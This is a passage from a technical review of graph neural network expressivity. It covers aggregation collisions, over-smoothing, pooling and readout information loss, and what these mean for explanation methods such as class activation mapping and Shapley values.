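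Rosenbluth also compares the bound with the total number of non-isomorphic graphs, but overstates that number by calling it doubly exponential. A graph on $n$ nodes has $n(n-1)/2$ possible edges, and renaming the nodes produces up to $n!$ versions of the same graph, so the number is about $2^{n(n-1)/2}/n!$, with an exponent close to $n^2/2$. For ten nodes, this gives about 9.7 million, whereas $2^{2^{10}}$ has 309 digits. The correct number still grows faster than every polynomial, so the comparison holds.

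The theorem covers sum, mean and max aggregation in models with fixed depth, ReLU activations and rational weights, on graphs whose nodes all have the same feature. Rosenbluth leaves open whether it extends to softmax, which attention networks such as GAT use to weight neighbours, because softmax involves exponentials. Rosenbluth and Grohe showed in 2025 that a recurrent network, whose depth is not fixed because it repeats its layers as often as the graph requires, can match colour refinement on graphs of all sizes.

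For networks that mix means with sums, the theorem needs a qualification that the paper omits. The proof bounds how large a sum can get, which limits the number of bits only if the summands are whole numbers or have a common denominator. Every term of $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}$ is short, but writing the total as an exact fraction takes a number of digits roughly proportional to $n$. Networks that only use sums and maxima avoid this problem because their fixed weights also fix the denominators. A network that adds means over neighbourhoods of different sizes does not avoid it, so the bound applies only if the network rounds its values to $O(\log n)$ bits, though real computers do round.

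On graphs of ordinary size, the bound is too loose to matter. A vector of 64 single-precision numbers has 2,048 bits, so it can in principle take up to $2^{2048}$ values. The theorem rules out a single model that matches colour refinement on all graphs, but it does not show that a network loses information on a molecule of 30 atoms.

### Different embeddings that are too close to use

Because a tiny difference between embeddings can be too small to use, a stricter requirement than being one-to-one is that embeddings preserve distances up to constant factors. Let $\rho(G, H)$ be a distance between graphs that is zero exactly when the Weisfeiler-Leman test cannot separate them. An embedding $F$ is bi-Lipschitz if there are constants $0 < c \le C$ such that

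$$c\,\rho(G,H) \le \lVert F(G) - F(H) \rVert \le C\,\rho(G,H)$$

for all pairs of graphs. The left-hand inequality prevents clearly different graphs from getting almost identical embeddings. Sum-based networks can be one-to-one, but *FSW-GNN* (2024), by Sverdlov, Davidson, Dym and Amir, notes that they are never bi-Lipschitz.

Davidson and Dym (2024), in *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem using the neighbourhoods {{−ε, ε}} and {{−2ε, 2ε}}. Suppose the network applies $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - b)$ to each value and adds the results. If $b$ is above $2\varepsilon$, every term is 0. If $b$ is below $-2\varepsilon$, the ReLU leaves every term unchanged and both sums equal $-2b$. The sums differ only if $b$ lies between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $b$ drawn at random between −1 and 1, this happens for 2 per cent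 of units, and even then the difference is at most 0.01. A smooth function such as the sigmoid gives different sums for almost every $b$, but the terms proportional to $\varepsilon$ cancel, so the difference is of order $\varepsilon^2$, or 0.0001.

Stacking layers makes this information loss worse. Davidson and Dym measure the effect with an exponent $\alpha$, which is ideally 1. In the worst case, two inputs a small distance $d$ apart get embeddings about $d^\alpha$ apart, averaged over random weights. They prove that $\alpha$ is at least $1 + (K+1)/2$ for a $K$-layer network with ReLU and at least $2^{K+1}$ with smooth activations. For three layers, these bounds are 3 and 16, so inputs 0.1 apart could end up only about 0.001 apart with ReLU and about $10^{-16}$ apart with a smooth activation. The second difference is too small to distinguish two numbers near 1 in single precision.

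They also built pairs of trees with such ±ε neighbourhoods at the leaves. Three rounds of the Weisfeiler-Leman test distinguish the trees in each pair, but GIN, GCN and GAT classifiers all scored 50 per cent after training, no better than chance. A network that sorts the neighbours' values instead of adding them scored 100 per cent. The trees were designed to be hard, and the gap nearly disappears on ordinary data. On NCI1, for example, the sorting network scored 83.6 per cent and GIN scored 82.7 per cent.

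An aggregator can separate multisets well without being one-to-one. A sum of ReLU units of any fixed width gives the same output for some different multisets of real numbers, while a sum of smooth units can avoid such collisions. Even so, Davidson and Dym find that wide ReLU networks usually separate a given pair of multisets by a larger margin than smooth ones do. This weakens Huang and colleagues' inference that aggregators that are not one-to-one lead to worse explanations, because an aggregator with some collisions can leave an explainer with more usable evidence than one with none.

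### Over-smoothing and over-squashing

Deep networks have two other well-known problems that also go by the name of information loss, and neither requires a collision.

Over-smoothing means that the embeddings of different nodes become more alike as the number of layers grows. Take a path of four nodes with values (1, 0, 0, 0), and let each layer replace a node's value with the mean of its own value and its neighbours' values. The values are about (0.42, 0.28, 0.11, 0) after two layers and about (0.2007, 0.2003, 0.1997, 0.1993) after twenty, and they keep approaching 0.2. On this graph the averaging step is one-to-one, so exact arithmetic could recover the starting values from the final ones. But undoing twenty layers can magnify a rounding error by a factor of roughly $6^{20}$, or about $4 \times 10^{15}$.

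Over-squashing means that information from distant nodes has to pass through a bottleneck in the graph and barely affects the embedding at the other end. In a binary tree, 1,024 nodes lie ten steps below the root, and everything the root receives from them arrives through its two children. If each node averages its children's values, one of those 1,024 nodes contributes less than a thousandth of the result. The root's embedding may still be quite unlike that of other nodes, so over-squashing can occur without over-smoothing. (If the network has fewer than ten layers, nothing arrives from those nodes at all, which researchers call under-reaching.)

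The ring and the triangles, by contrast, have exactly the same embeddings, so neither higher precision nor better training could separate them.

The aggregator may still contribute to over-squashing. Sverdlov (2026), in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, argues that the damage from an aggregator that distorts distances grows each time the network applies it. The thesis tests this with FSW-GNN, whose aggregator preserves distances between multisets up to constant factors. Each network had to carry information from a source node to a target $r$ steps away, on a ring and on two other kinds of graph. FSW-GNN was always correct at the tested distances up to $r = 15$, while the other networks began to fail at much shorter distances. Beyond about $r = 20$, FSW-GNN also became less accurate.

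### Message passing complexity

The Weisfeiler-Leman test gives a yes-or-no answer, but over-squashing and over-smoothing are matters of degree. Kemper and colleagues therefore propose a version of the test in which messages can get lost. In each round, a message to node $v$ survives with probability $1/(d_v + 1)$, where $d_v$ is the number of $v$'s neighbours. The same applies to the message by which a node passes on its own colour to the next round. The final colour of $v$ is then random, and the message passing complexity of a task $f$ on a graph $G$ is

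$$\mathrm{MPC}(f_v, G) = -\log P\left[\text{the colour of } v \text{ after } L \text{ rounds determines } f_v(G)\right].$$

The complexity is 0 if the colour always determines the answer. It is infinite exactly when no message-passing network with $L$ layers could solve the task.

Suppose every node has three neighbours, and a five-layer network must output at $v$ the feature of a node five steps away, with only one path between them. Each message gets through with probability 1/4, so all five do with probability 1/1,024, and the complexity is at least 6.9. Adding a virtual node, which is an artificial node joined to all the others, shortens the route to two steps. On a graph of 50 nodes, the complexity is then at most about 5.5, however far apart the two nodes are. The yes-or-no theory gives no reason to add a virtual node, because a network with one still cannot separate more graphs than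 the ordinary test can.

Kemper and colleagues tested this prediction on random graphs of 50 nodes, each with three neighbours. With five layers, every network without a virtual node failed at distance five, although the task is possible in principle. The GCN with a virtual node succeeded. They found a similar pattern on graphs of real peptide molecules.

In another experiment, the networks only had to recover each node's own original feature, one of ten classes. Most got worse at this as they got deeper, and accuracy had a rank correlation of −1 with complexity. This is limited support for the complexity measure, since the number of layers would have the same correlation with any accuracy that falls at every step. GraphSAGE and CIN, a network that passes messages along rings as well as edges, stayed at 100 per cent at every depth because they learn separately how much weight to give a node's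 own vector. The complexity measure ignores such design details and treats sum and mean aggregation alike.

The result still matters for explainers that work from final embeddings, since they may need to identify what kind of node each embedding belongs to. These networks often lost that information even though they were trained only to preserve it. Training a network to predict a molecule's label does less to encourage its preservation.

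In the last experiment, a node had to name all the members of a ring that passes through it, in random graphs where every node has four neighbours. Every node had a unique label, so a single round of the ordinary test separates any two different graphs, and the collision between the ring and the triangles cannot occur. The task was still hard for standard networks. For a six-node ring, their complexity is at least 8.3, while that of GSN, which receives information about rings as extra node features, is at most 4.8. GSN and FragNet, which adds an extra node for each ring, did better in the experiment, as expected from these values. Networks with a lower complexity on this task also made better predictions on ZINC, where the ordinary test already separates almost all the molecules.

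## What pooling and readout discard

A network that labels whole graphs can also lose information in the readout, which combines all the node embeddings into a single vector. Some networks first shrink the graph by merging or dropping nodes, a step called pooling. Both steps can discard distinctions that message passing kept. An explainer can avoid this loss by using the node embeddings from before either step.

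### Mean, max and sum readouts

Suppose a graph has three nodes with the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). Two copies of it with no edge between them form a graph of six nodes. No messages pass between the copies, so each embedding occurs twice.

| Readout | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (⅓, 1) | (⅓, 1) |
| Max | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Sum | (1, 3) | (2, 6) |

The mean is the same for a graph and for two copies of it taken together. So is the max, which also loses counts in more ordinary cases. Suppose one coordinate is 1 at the nitrogen atom of each nitro group and 0 at all other atoms. The max of that coordinate is 1 whether a molecule has one nitro group or five.

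The sum gives the number of nitro groups, but it doesn't show which atoms contributed to that number. The total (1, 3) in the table could also have come from the embeddings (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 1).

In practice, the choice of readout often matters less than these examples suggest. Che, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared nine readouts in *Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale*, using the same design for the encoder, the part of the network that computes node embeddings. The networks had to recognise 16 properties of directed graphs, such as whether every node has exactly one outgoing edge. On an overall score where 1 is average, the mean readout scored 0.996, the sum readout 0.992, and the best readout, which learns a weight for each node, 1.035.

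In a harder version, each graph with the property had a counterpart that lacked it and differed by only one or two edges. For two of the properties, all nine readouts stayed near chance (50 per cent). The encoder may be the cause, since a readout cannot use a difference that is missing from the embeddings.

### Linear readouts depend only on the average

Talhi, Wolf and Monod (2026), in *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts*, prove a general limit on linear readouts, which include the sum and the mean. Let $M$ be a matrix with one row for each node's embedding, and let $f$ be a linear readout that ignores the order of the rows. Then $f(PM) = f(M)$ for each of the $n!$ reorderings $P$ of $n$ nodes, and averaging over all of them gives

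$$f(M) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_P f(PM) = f\left(\frac{1}{n!}\sum_P PM\right) = f(M_{\mathrm{avg}}).$$

The second equality holds because $f$ is linear. In $M_{\mathrm{avg}}$, every row is the mean of the rows of $M$. For two nodes with values 1 and 3, the two orders are (1, 3) and (3, 1), and their average is (2, 2). Any linear readout therefore gives (1, 3) and (2, 2) the same output.

Matrices with identical rows form the fixed subspace, because reordering the nodes leaves them unchanged. Replacing $M$ by $M_{\mathrm{avg}}$ projects $M$ onto this subspace and erases all differences between nodes. For a molecule of 30 atoms with 64-dimensional embeddings, the readout receives 64 numbers instead of 1,920.

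This is true of every encoder, but an encoder can compensate by putting the information it needs into the average. For instance, it can output each value's square along with the value, which is enough to separate (1, 3) from (2, 2). The theorem therefore limits what a linear readout can extract from given embeddings, but a network trained together with its readout can adapt to that limit.

Talhi and colleagues propose a readout that also uses the symmetries of the graph:

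1. Find the graph's symmetries, meaning the renamings of its nodes that leave the edges unchanged.
2. Build a symmetric matrix with a row and a column for each node. Fill it with random numbers, but use the same number for any two pairs of nodes that a symmetry maps onto each other.
3. Project the embeddings onto each eigenspace of this matrix.
4. Summarise each projection with a few statistics, such as its overall size, and join these into one vector.

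The eigenspaces of a six-node ring have dimensions 1, 1, 2 and 2, and those of two triangles have dimensions 1, 1 and 4. In both graphs, one eigenspace holds the average over the nodes, and the others hold the differences between nodes, which a sum discards.

The new readout did very well on symmetric graphs. With untrained encoders, it separated 33 of 36 pairs of graphs that the Weisfeiler-Leman test cannot tell apart, while the standard readouts separated none. With the new readout, a trained classifier told two well-known 16-node graphs apart with 100 per cent accuracy, compared with about 45 per cent with standard readouts. The researchers also ran the official protocol of BREC, a benchmark of 400 pairs of hard-to-distinguish graphs, on its first 260 pairs. GIN separated 56 of these with the new readout and none with a sum.

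These results don't support the paper's claim that standard readouts discard structure that the embeddings contain. All nodes had the same starting feature, and 24 of the 36 pairs consisted of a ring and two rings of half its size. Message passing gives every node in such a pair the same embedding, so a sum has no differences between nodes to discard. The new readout can only have separated these graphs through the projections, which it computes from the graph itself. The same is true of the two 16-node graphs, in which every node has six neighbours, and of 48 of the 56 BREC pairs, which also consist of regular graphs.

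Results on real molecules were mixed. The new readout raised the AUC on MolHIV, a classification dataset, from 0.71 to 0.78, and to 0.79 when combined with a sum. On ZINC, it increased the average error from 0.38 to 0.61. It can also be slow. On a sample of BREC graphs, the median time was 8 milliseconds per graph, but the slowest one per cent took more than seven minutes each.

### Pooling as select, reduce and connect

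Pooling replaces a graph of $N$ nodes with a smaller graph of $K$ supernodes, on which message passing can continue. *Torch Geometric Pool*, a software library by Abate, Marisca and Bianchi (2025), implements 20 pooling methods within a common framework. Its core is three steps:

- **Select** assigns nodes to supernodes. The result is an $N \times K$ matrix $S$, whose entry $s_{ij}$ is the share of node $i$ that goes to supernode $j$.
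- **Reduce** computes the supernodes' embeddings, for example as $X' = S^\top X$.
- **Connect** computes the edges between supernodes, for example as $A' = S^\top A S$.

Suppose a path has four nodes, a, b, c and d, with embeddings 1, 2, 3 and 4. If sum pooling merges a and b into one supernode and c and d into another, the supernodes' embeddings are 3 and 7, and the edge between b and c becomes the edge between the supernodes. A sum readout is the special case in which all nodes merge into a single supernode.

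*The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks* (Bianchi and Lachi, 2023) gives three conditions under which pooling keeps two graphs distinguishable. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the node embeddings of the two graphs after message passing.

1. The totals differ: $\sum_i x_i \neq \sum_i y_i$.
2. Every node contributes the same total share: $\sum_j s_{ij} = \lambda$ for all $i$, with the same $\lambda > 0$ for both graphs.
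3. The reduce step is $X' = S^\top X$.

The proof adds up the embeddings of the supernodes:

$$\sum_j x'_j = \sum_j \sum_i s_{ij} x_i = \sum_i x_i \sum_j s_{ij} = \lambda \sum_i x_i.$$

Pooling thus preserves the total up to the factor $\lambda$. If two graphs have different totals before pooling, their totals still differ afterwards, so the pooled graphs cannot have the same embeddings. In the path example, the total is 10 before and after. It stays 10 if b belongs half to each supernode, which gives the supernodes embeddings of 2 and 8.

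This guarantee is modest because condition 1 means that a sum readout could tell the graphs apart before pooling, and the proof shows only that pooling keeps them distinguishable. Even merging all the nodes into one supernode satisfies conditions 2 and 3. Later work has nevertheless adopted such conditions for other kinds of data, including hypergraphs in *Beyond Convolution* (2026) and protein structures in *Multi-Scale Protein Structure Modelling with Geometric Graph U-Nets* (2025).

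### EXPWL1 and newer tests

Bianchi and Lachi checked ten pooling methods against their conditions and tested them on EXPWL1, a dataset they built for the purpose. Each of its 3,000 graphs encodes a logical formula and is labelled by whether that formula can be satisfied. The graphs come in pairs that have opposite labels and that the Weisfeiler-Leman test can tell apart. Most of the networks had two GIN layers, a pooling step that removed about 90 per cent of the nodes, a third GIN layer and a sum readout. Without the pooling step, such a network reached 99.3 per cent accuracy.

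| Pooling method | Select step | Meets conditions 2 and 3 | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPool, MinCut, DMoN | splits each node into shares that add up to 1 | yes | 97.0 to 99.0 |
| Graclus, k-MIS | puts each node into one cluster | yes, if the reduce step is a sum | 99.9 |
| ECPool | merges the two ends of high-scoring edges | only partly | 100.0 |
| Top-k, PanPool, SAGPool, ASAPool | keeps the highest-scoring nodes | no | 63.2 to 83.5 |

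ECPool's entry departs from the paper, which counts it as meeting all the conditions. ECPool multiplies the embedding of each merged pair by the score of their edge. If it merges nodes with the values 2 and 4 and the score is 0.5, the supernode gets 3 instead of 6, so the total changes. Its perfect accuracy is still compatible with the theorem, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. (It also had an easier task, since memory limits meant that it removed only about 80 per cent of the nodes.)

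The methods in the last row violate condition 2 because a dropped node contributes nothing. Top-k, for instance, scores each node by multiplying its embedding by a learned vector. Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, the learned vector is a number $p$, and Top-k keeps two of five nodes. One graph has the embeddings {{4, 4, 2, 1, 1}} and another has {{4, 4, 3, 1, 1}}. Top-k keeps the two 4s if $p$ is positive and the two 1s if $p$ is negative. Either way, it drops the only node that differs, and training cannot prevent this. Bianchi and Lachi give a similar example.

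Two random controls support this account. A random soft assignment, which still preserves the total, scored 91.7 per cent, well above every method that drops nodes. Keeping random nodes scored 62.8 per cent. The random assignment probably scored lower than the learned ones because it scrambles the connections between supernodes, which the third GIN layer uses.

Discarding information does less harm when the evidence has already spread further through the graph. In networks without pooling, a max readout scored 66.5 per cent after two GIN layers, against 92.1 per cent for a sum. After three layers the gap narrowed to one percentage point (98.3 against 99.3 per cent), because by then a single node's embedding often contained enough information to classify the graph.

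EXPWL1 now leaves little room for improvement. In *Boosting Graph Pooling with Persistent Homology* (2024), DiffPool's score on it rose from 97.0 to 99.3 per cent. Newer work shows that pooling can separate graphs that message passing cannot, if the select step uses information that message passing lacks. Lachi, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Pooling Provably Improves Expressivity*, give the example of a rule that merges each connected component into one supernode. The ring of six nodes then becomes one supernode, and the two triangles become two supernodes. In a longer paper, *Expressive Pooling for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the same group confirmed on BREC that suitable pooling methods increase the number of graphs a network can distinguish.

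Merging a cluster can also destroy information about its internal structure. Sbicego, Dong and Thanou (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Pooling-Induced Substructures*, compare two graphs that each consist of two four-node clusters. The clusters are paths in one graph and stars with three leaves in the other. In each graph, six edges connect the two clusters so that every node has three neighbours. If all nodes have the same feature, message passing gives them all the same embedding, and pooling turns both graphs into two identical supernodes joined by six edges. A single round of message passing within each cluster would distinguish the path from the star.

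Sbicego and colleagues therefore built a network that passes messages on the full graph and also processes each cluster as a separate graph. They tested it on two new synthetic datasets, where the label depends on either how communities of nodes connect to each other or how large the communities are. At medium difficulty it scored 99.1 and 95.7 per cent, while GIN without pooling scored 52.5 and 53.7 per cent.

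The same datasets reverse part of the EXPWL1 ranking. On the first dataset, SAGPool and ASAPool, which drop nodes, did best among the established learned methods, while DiffPool and MinCut did no better than a network without pooling. On the second, none of these methods beat the network without pooling. Nodes had no informative features in either dataset, so DiffPool and MinCut had little to base their clusters on. *The Role of Node Features in Graph Pooling* (2026) also finds that features largely determine how well pooling works. Whether a method preserves the total is therefore a poor guide to which method will perform best on a new task.

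### Telling graphs apart without locating the difference

Bianchi and Lachi's conditions concern whether two graphs remain distinguishable after pooling. An explanation has to show where in the graph the evidence is, and pooling can lose that location even when it meets all three conditions.

Suppose nodes a, b and c form a cluster, with embeddings 0, 0 and 5 in one graph and 0, 0 and 0 in another. The supernode's embedding is 5 in the first graph and 0 in the second, so a classifier can tell the graphs apart. But the 5 could have come from any of the three nodes. *Torch Geometric Pool* includes a fourth step, lift, which carries the supernodes' embeddings back to the original nodes as $SX'$. In the first graph, it assigns 5 to all three nodes. An explainer that starts from the pooled graph can therefore identify the cluster but not which node the 5 came from.

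Top-k fails the conditions but can preserve location better than a method that meets them, because each node it keeps is a single node of the original graph. If it keeps c, the 5 stays at c.

### Class activation mapping

An explainer can avoid these losses by working from the node embeddings before pooling or readout. Class activation mapping, a method first developed for images, does this for networks with a simple final stage. Suppose the network has no pooling layers, its readout is a sum, and its classifier is linear, with a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each class $c$. The score for the class is then

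$$y_c = w_c \cdot \sum_v h_v + b_c = \sum_v w_c \cdot h_v + b_c.$$

The score splits exactly into one term per node, plus a constant. For example, suppose three nodes have embeddings (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3), with $w_c = (1, -1)$ and $b_c = 0.5$. The nodes' terms are 2, 0 and −3, and the score is −0.5. A mean readout divides each term by the number of nodes.

This explanation contains information that the readout has discarded. One graph might have the node embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2), and another (1, 1) and (1, 1). The embeddings in each graph sum to (2, 2), so the network must make the same prediction for both. With the same weights as before, the terms are 2 and −2 in the first graph and 0 and 0 in the second. The explainer can therefore show that the two nodes in the first graph cancel each other out, although the classifier received only their total.

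*BAGEL* defines the method for graphs with a ReLU around each node's term. The ReLU turns the terms 2, 0 and −3 into 2, 0 and 0, so they no longer add up to the score, and the explanation omits the strongest evidence against the class.

The score also no longer splits into one term per node when the classifier is nonlinear. *Grad-CAM* (2016) extends the method to such classifiers by using the gradient of the score in place of the weights, and proves that this gives the same explanation, up to a constant factor, when the readout is a mean and the classifier is linear. In other cases the terms need not add up to the score. If the classifier squares the total and two nodes each have the value 1, the score is 4 and its gradient is also 4, so each node's term is 4 and the terms sum to 8, twice the score.

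If the network has pooling layers, the formula gives one term per supernode. These terms can be divided among the original nodes only if no nonlinear operation follows pooling, since $w_c \cdot x'_j$ is then the sum of $s_{ij}\, w_c \cdot x_i$ over all nodes $i$. Most networks with pooling do more message passing afterward, which rules out this division.

Even without pooling, each term belongs to an embedding that summarises a whole neighbourhood. In the earlier path of four nodes, two layers of summing turn the features 1, 0, 0 and 0 into the embeddings 2, 2, 1 and 0. With a weight of 1 and no constant, the score is 5, and class activation mapping splits it into 2, 2, 1 and 0. This split is exact for the embeddings, but it assigns three fifths of the score to the other nodes, although all of it comes from the first node's feature.

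The image version relies on a similar step from the network's last layer back to its input. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "a huge leap of trust", but considers it roughly justified because image networks keep information close to where it started. In a small graph, however, a few layers of message passing can carry a feature to most of the nodes.

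## Why the same embedding can need different explanations

Class activation mapping can explain two graphs differently even when the readout has given them the same vector, because it goes back to the node embeddings. If the node embeddings match as well, an explainer that works from them has no difference left to find. The argument against such explainers has three premises:

1. Two inputs have the same embeddings.
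2. No single explanation is correct for both inputs.
3. The explainer's output depends only on the embeddings.

The explainer then gives both inputs the same explanation, which is wrong for at least one of them. Choosing an explanation at random does not help, because the explainer would draw from the same distribution for both inputs.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so only the premises can be disputed. Huang and colleagues give no reason why inputs with the same embedding should need different explanations, but a small example shows that they can.

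### Two stars that a max cannot separate

A star is a central node with an edge to each of several leaves. In this example, the centre has type c, each leaf has type a or b, and the types are one-hot encoded as node features. A max-aggregating network has to predict whether the centre has a neighbour of type b. We compare the one-b star, with leaves {{a, b}}, and the two-b star, with leaves {{a, b, b}}.

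The embeddings of these stars match at every depth, whatever the weights. At the start, nodes of the same type have the same vector. Suppose this still holds after some number of layers. In the next layer, the centre of the one-b star takes the maximum over one a-vector and one b-vector, and the centre of the other star takes it over one a-vector and two b-vectors. Repeating a vector does not change a maximum, so the centres still match. Each leaf has only the centre as a neighbour, so leaves of the same type match too. The network therefore makes the same prediction for both stars, and "yes" is correct for both.

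Now delete some edges and run the network again. Call an edge to a leaf of type b a b-edge, and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the edges in $S$ remain. It is 1 if $S$ includes a b-edge and 0 otherwise. The leave-one-out importance of an edge $e$ is the drop in output when that edge alone disappears:

$$v(E) - v(E \setminus \{e\}).$$

This is 1 − 0 = 1 for the b-edge in the one-b star and 1 − 1 = 0 for either b-edge in the two-b star, because the other b-edge still supports the prediction.

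The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, instead averages the effect of adding $e$ over all the orders in which one could add the edges. With $m$ edges in total, it is

$$\phi_e = \sum_{S \subseteq E \setminus \{e\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{e\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

In the two-b star, adding a b-edge raises the output if $S$ is empty (weight 1/3) or contains only the a-edge (weight 1/6). It doesn't change the output if $S$ already contains the other b-edge. Each b-edge therefore has a Shapley value of 1/2, while the b-edge in the one-b star has a value of 1.

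| Question about the prediction | One-b star | Two-b star |
|---|---|---|
| How many deletions flip it? | 1 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out importance of a b-edge | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of a b-edge | 1 | 1/2 |
| Which edges lead to a b? | the b-edge | both b-edges |

An explainer that scores each edge from the embeddings of its two endpoints must give all three b-edges the same score. That score differs from the leave-one-out importance by at least 1/2 in one of the stars. For Shapley values, a score of 3/4 minimizes the larger error, and it is off by 1/4 in both stars.

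The average error depends on how often each type of star occurs. If a share $p$ of all b-edges come from one-b stars and the rest from two-b stars, the smallest possible mean squared error for leave-one-out importance is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.01$.

A one-to-one sum distinguishes the two stars. If the leaves have one-hot features, with one coordinate each for a and b, the features sum to (1, 1) in the one-b star and (1, 2) in the two-b star. An explainer can then use the number $n$ of b-leaves to compute each b-leaf's Shapley value, which is $1/n$, and its leave-one-out importance, which is 1 if $n = 1$ and 0 if $n$ is larger.

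A sum-based network that outputs "yes" whenever $n \geq 1$ matches the max-based network's output on every star, including stars with deleted edges. The correct scores are therefore the same for both networks, but only the sum-based network's embeddings contain the information needed to compute them.

### Enough for the label, too little for the evidence

Information theory gives a general form of this limit. Let $G$ be a random input graph, $Z$ its embeddings, $T$ the correct explanation and $\hat{T}$ an explanation computed from $Z$ alone. The data processing inequality then gives

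$$I(T; \hat{T}) \le I(T; Z) \le I(T; G),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. No later computation can restore what $Z$ has lost about $T$.

Suppose the leaves are {{a}}, {{a, b}} or {{a, b, b}} with equal probability. Identifying the number of b-edges takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. The max-based embeddings of the centre and of any leaf type present provide only 0.92 bits, because they separate the star without a b from the other two but don't distinguish one b-edge from two. The label depends only on whether a b is present, so the embeddings contain everything needed to predict it, even though they lose the other 0.67 bits.

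A summary $Z$ is sufficient for the label $Y$ if $I(Y; Z) = I(Y; G)$. The max-based embeddings are sufficient for the label but not for the number of b-edges. In the extreme case, the summary is the label itself, which is sufficient but contains no information about where the evidence is.

Huang and colleagues prove that this gap can also undermine the objective that an explainer optimises. The graph information bottleneck, a common objective, looks for an explanation $G'$ that minimises

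$$I(G; G') - \alpha\, I(G'; Y), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The objective favours explanations that contain little information about the graph but much about the label. Any explanation can be replaced with a random draw that depends only on the label and has the same probabilities given each label. The draw is just as informative about the label and no more informative about the graph, so it scores at least as well. An optimal "explanation" can therefore merely encode the label, and the objective does not require the drawn edges to occur in $G$.

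The proof applies whenever the label is a deterministic function of the graph. The proposed remedy runs the network on $G'$ and compares its output with the label, so an arbitrary code no longer scores well.

### Can an explanation need what the network discarded?

A faithful explanation of how deletions affect a network's output can require information that the network discarded, even though the network cannot have used that information to compute its original output. In the example of the two stars, the number of b-leaves makes no difference to the output on the original graphs. But deleting a b-edge leaves {{a}} in one case and {{a, b}} in the other, and the network outputs 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Leave-one-out importance describes the network's behaviour on such altered graphs, which the embeddings of the original graph do not determine.

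The reply holds if the network's outputs also match on the altered graphs. For example, the max again loses a count when the stars have leaves {{a, b}} and {{a, a, b}}, but this collision does not affect the explanations. By both leave-one-out and Shapley value, the b-edge has an importance of 1 in both stars and every a-edge has an importance of 0.

Suppose the network's first layer maps types a and d to the same vector, both before aggregating and in the combine step. The network then gives the same output for the stars with leaves {{a, b}} and {{d, b}} after any matching deletions, so no explanation of the network has to distinguish a from d. An explainer that doesn't mark the d is less plausible to a chemist who expects to see it marked, but it is no less faithful to the network.

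*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a related problem with planted motifs, where motif A marks class 0 in the data and motif B marks class 1. A network can learn to output class 1 only if it finds B and class 0 otherwise, so A plays no part in the prediction. An explainer that does not find A has not made an error, and a one-to-one aggregator would not make A any more relevant.

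### When one explanation is correct for both

The argument also fails if the same explanation rule is right for both inputs. "All b-edges" is such a rule for the two stars, because keeping only these edges preserves each star's prediction and deleting them flips it. An explainer can follow this rule using only embeddings, by scoring every b-edge 1 and every a-edge 0.

If the ground truth is the set of all b-edges, this explainer has an AUC of 1 on both stars, so the star example gives no reason to expect a loss in AUC, the measure Huang and colleagues use in their experiments. A loss would be unavoidable only if the explainer could not distinguish a motif edge from a non-motif edge.

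Smaller explanations can be correct too, depending on the definition. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, compare several:

- A trivial explanation is a smallest subgraph that gives the same prediction.
- A prime implicant explanation is a subgraph that keeps the prediction however much of the remaining graph one adds back, and that contains no smaller subgraph with this property.
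- A faithful explanation must be both sufficient and necessary.

For the stars, a single b-edge is both a trivial and a prime implicant explanation. The two-b star has two such explanations, each sufficient but with zero necessity. Azzolin and colleagues prove the same for a classifier that checks whether a graph has any edge. One edge suffices, but deleting it from a graph with several edges does not change the prediction. An explanation can have nonzero necessity only if it overlaps with every prime implicant explanation, so in the two-b star it must include both b-edges.

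*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) also requires both properties, and measures them over a set of predictions as a probability of sufficiency and a probability of necessity. If half the inputs are one-b stars and half are two-b stars, explanations with a single b-edge score 100 per cent for sufficiency but 50 per cent for necessity, while explanations with all b-edges score 100 per cent on both.

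If an explainer had to mark only one of the two b-edges in the two-b star, it could not use their embeddings to choose between them. This tie arises because the two leaves are interchangeable in the graph, not because aggregation is lossy, so it would also occur in a sum-based network.

Multiple correct explanations also complicate benchmarks. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) notes that comparing an explanation with only one of several correct answers can make a good explainer look bad. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) avoids this problem on a task where the network predicts a node's distance from an infected node. It scores only nodes with a unique infection path. This makes the scoring fair but excludes inputs like the two-b star, where either of two pieces of evidence is enough, so such a benchmark is unlikely to reveal the errors expected from the star example.

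### Explainers that also see the graph

Many explainers use more than embeddings. Xia and colleagues describe a post-hoc explainer as receiving the input along with the prediction. They distinguish factual explanations, which preserve the prediction, from counterfactual ones, which are minimal sets of changes that alter it. An explainer that can edit the graph and rerun the network can test either kind directly.

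Several well-known methods explain a prediction by varying the input. GNNExplainer adjusts a mask on the input, and SubgraphX, as *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) summarises it, searches subgraphs and scores them with Shapley values. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* includes occlusion in its comparison, which removes parts of the input and records the change in output. Removing one edge at a time gives the leave-one-out importance by definition, so occlusion gets both stars right even though the network aggregates with a max.

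These tests take time. For a graph with 25 edges, computing all the leave-one-out scores takes 26 runs of the network, and computing exact Shapley values can require running it on all $2^{25}$ subsets of edges. Once the explainer is trained, scoring edges from embeddings takes only one run per graph.

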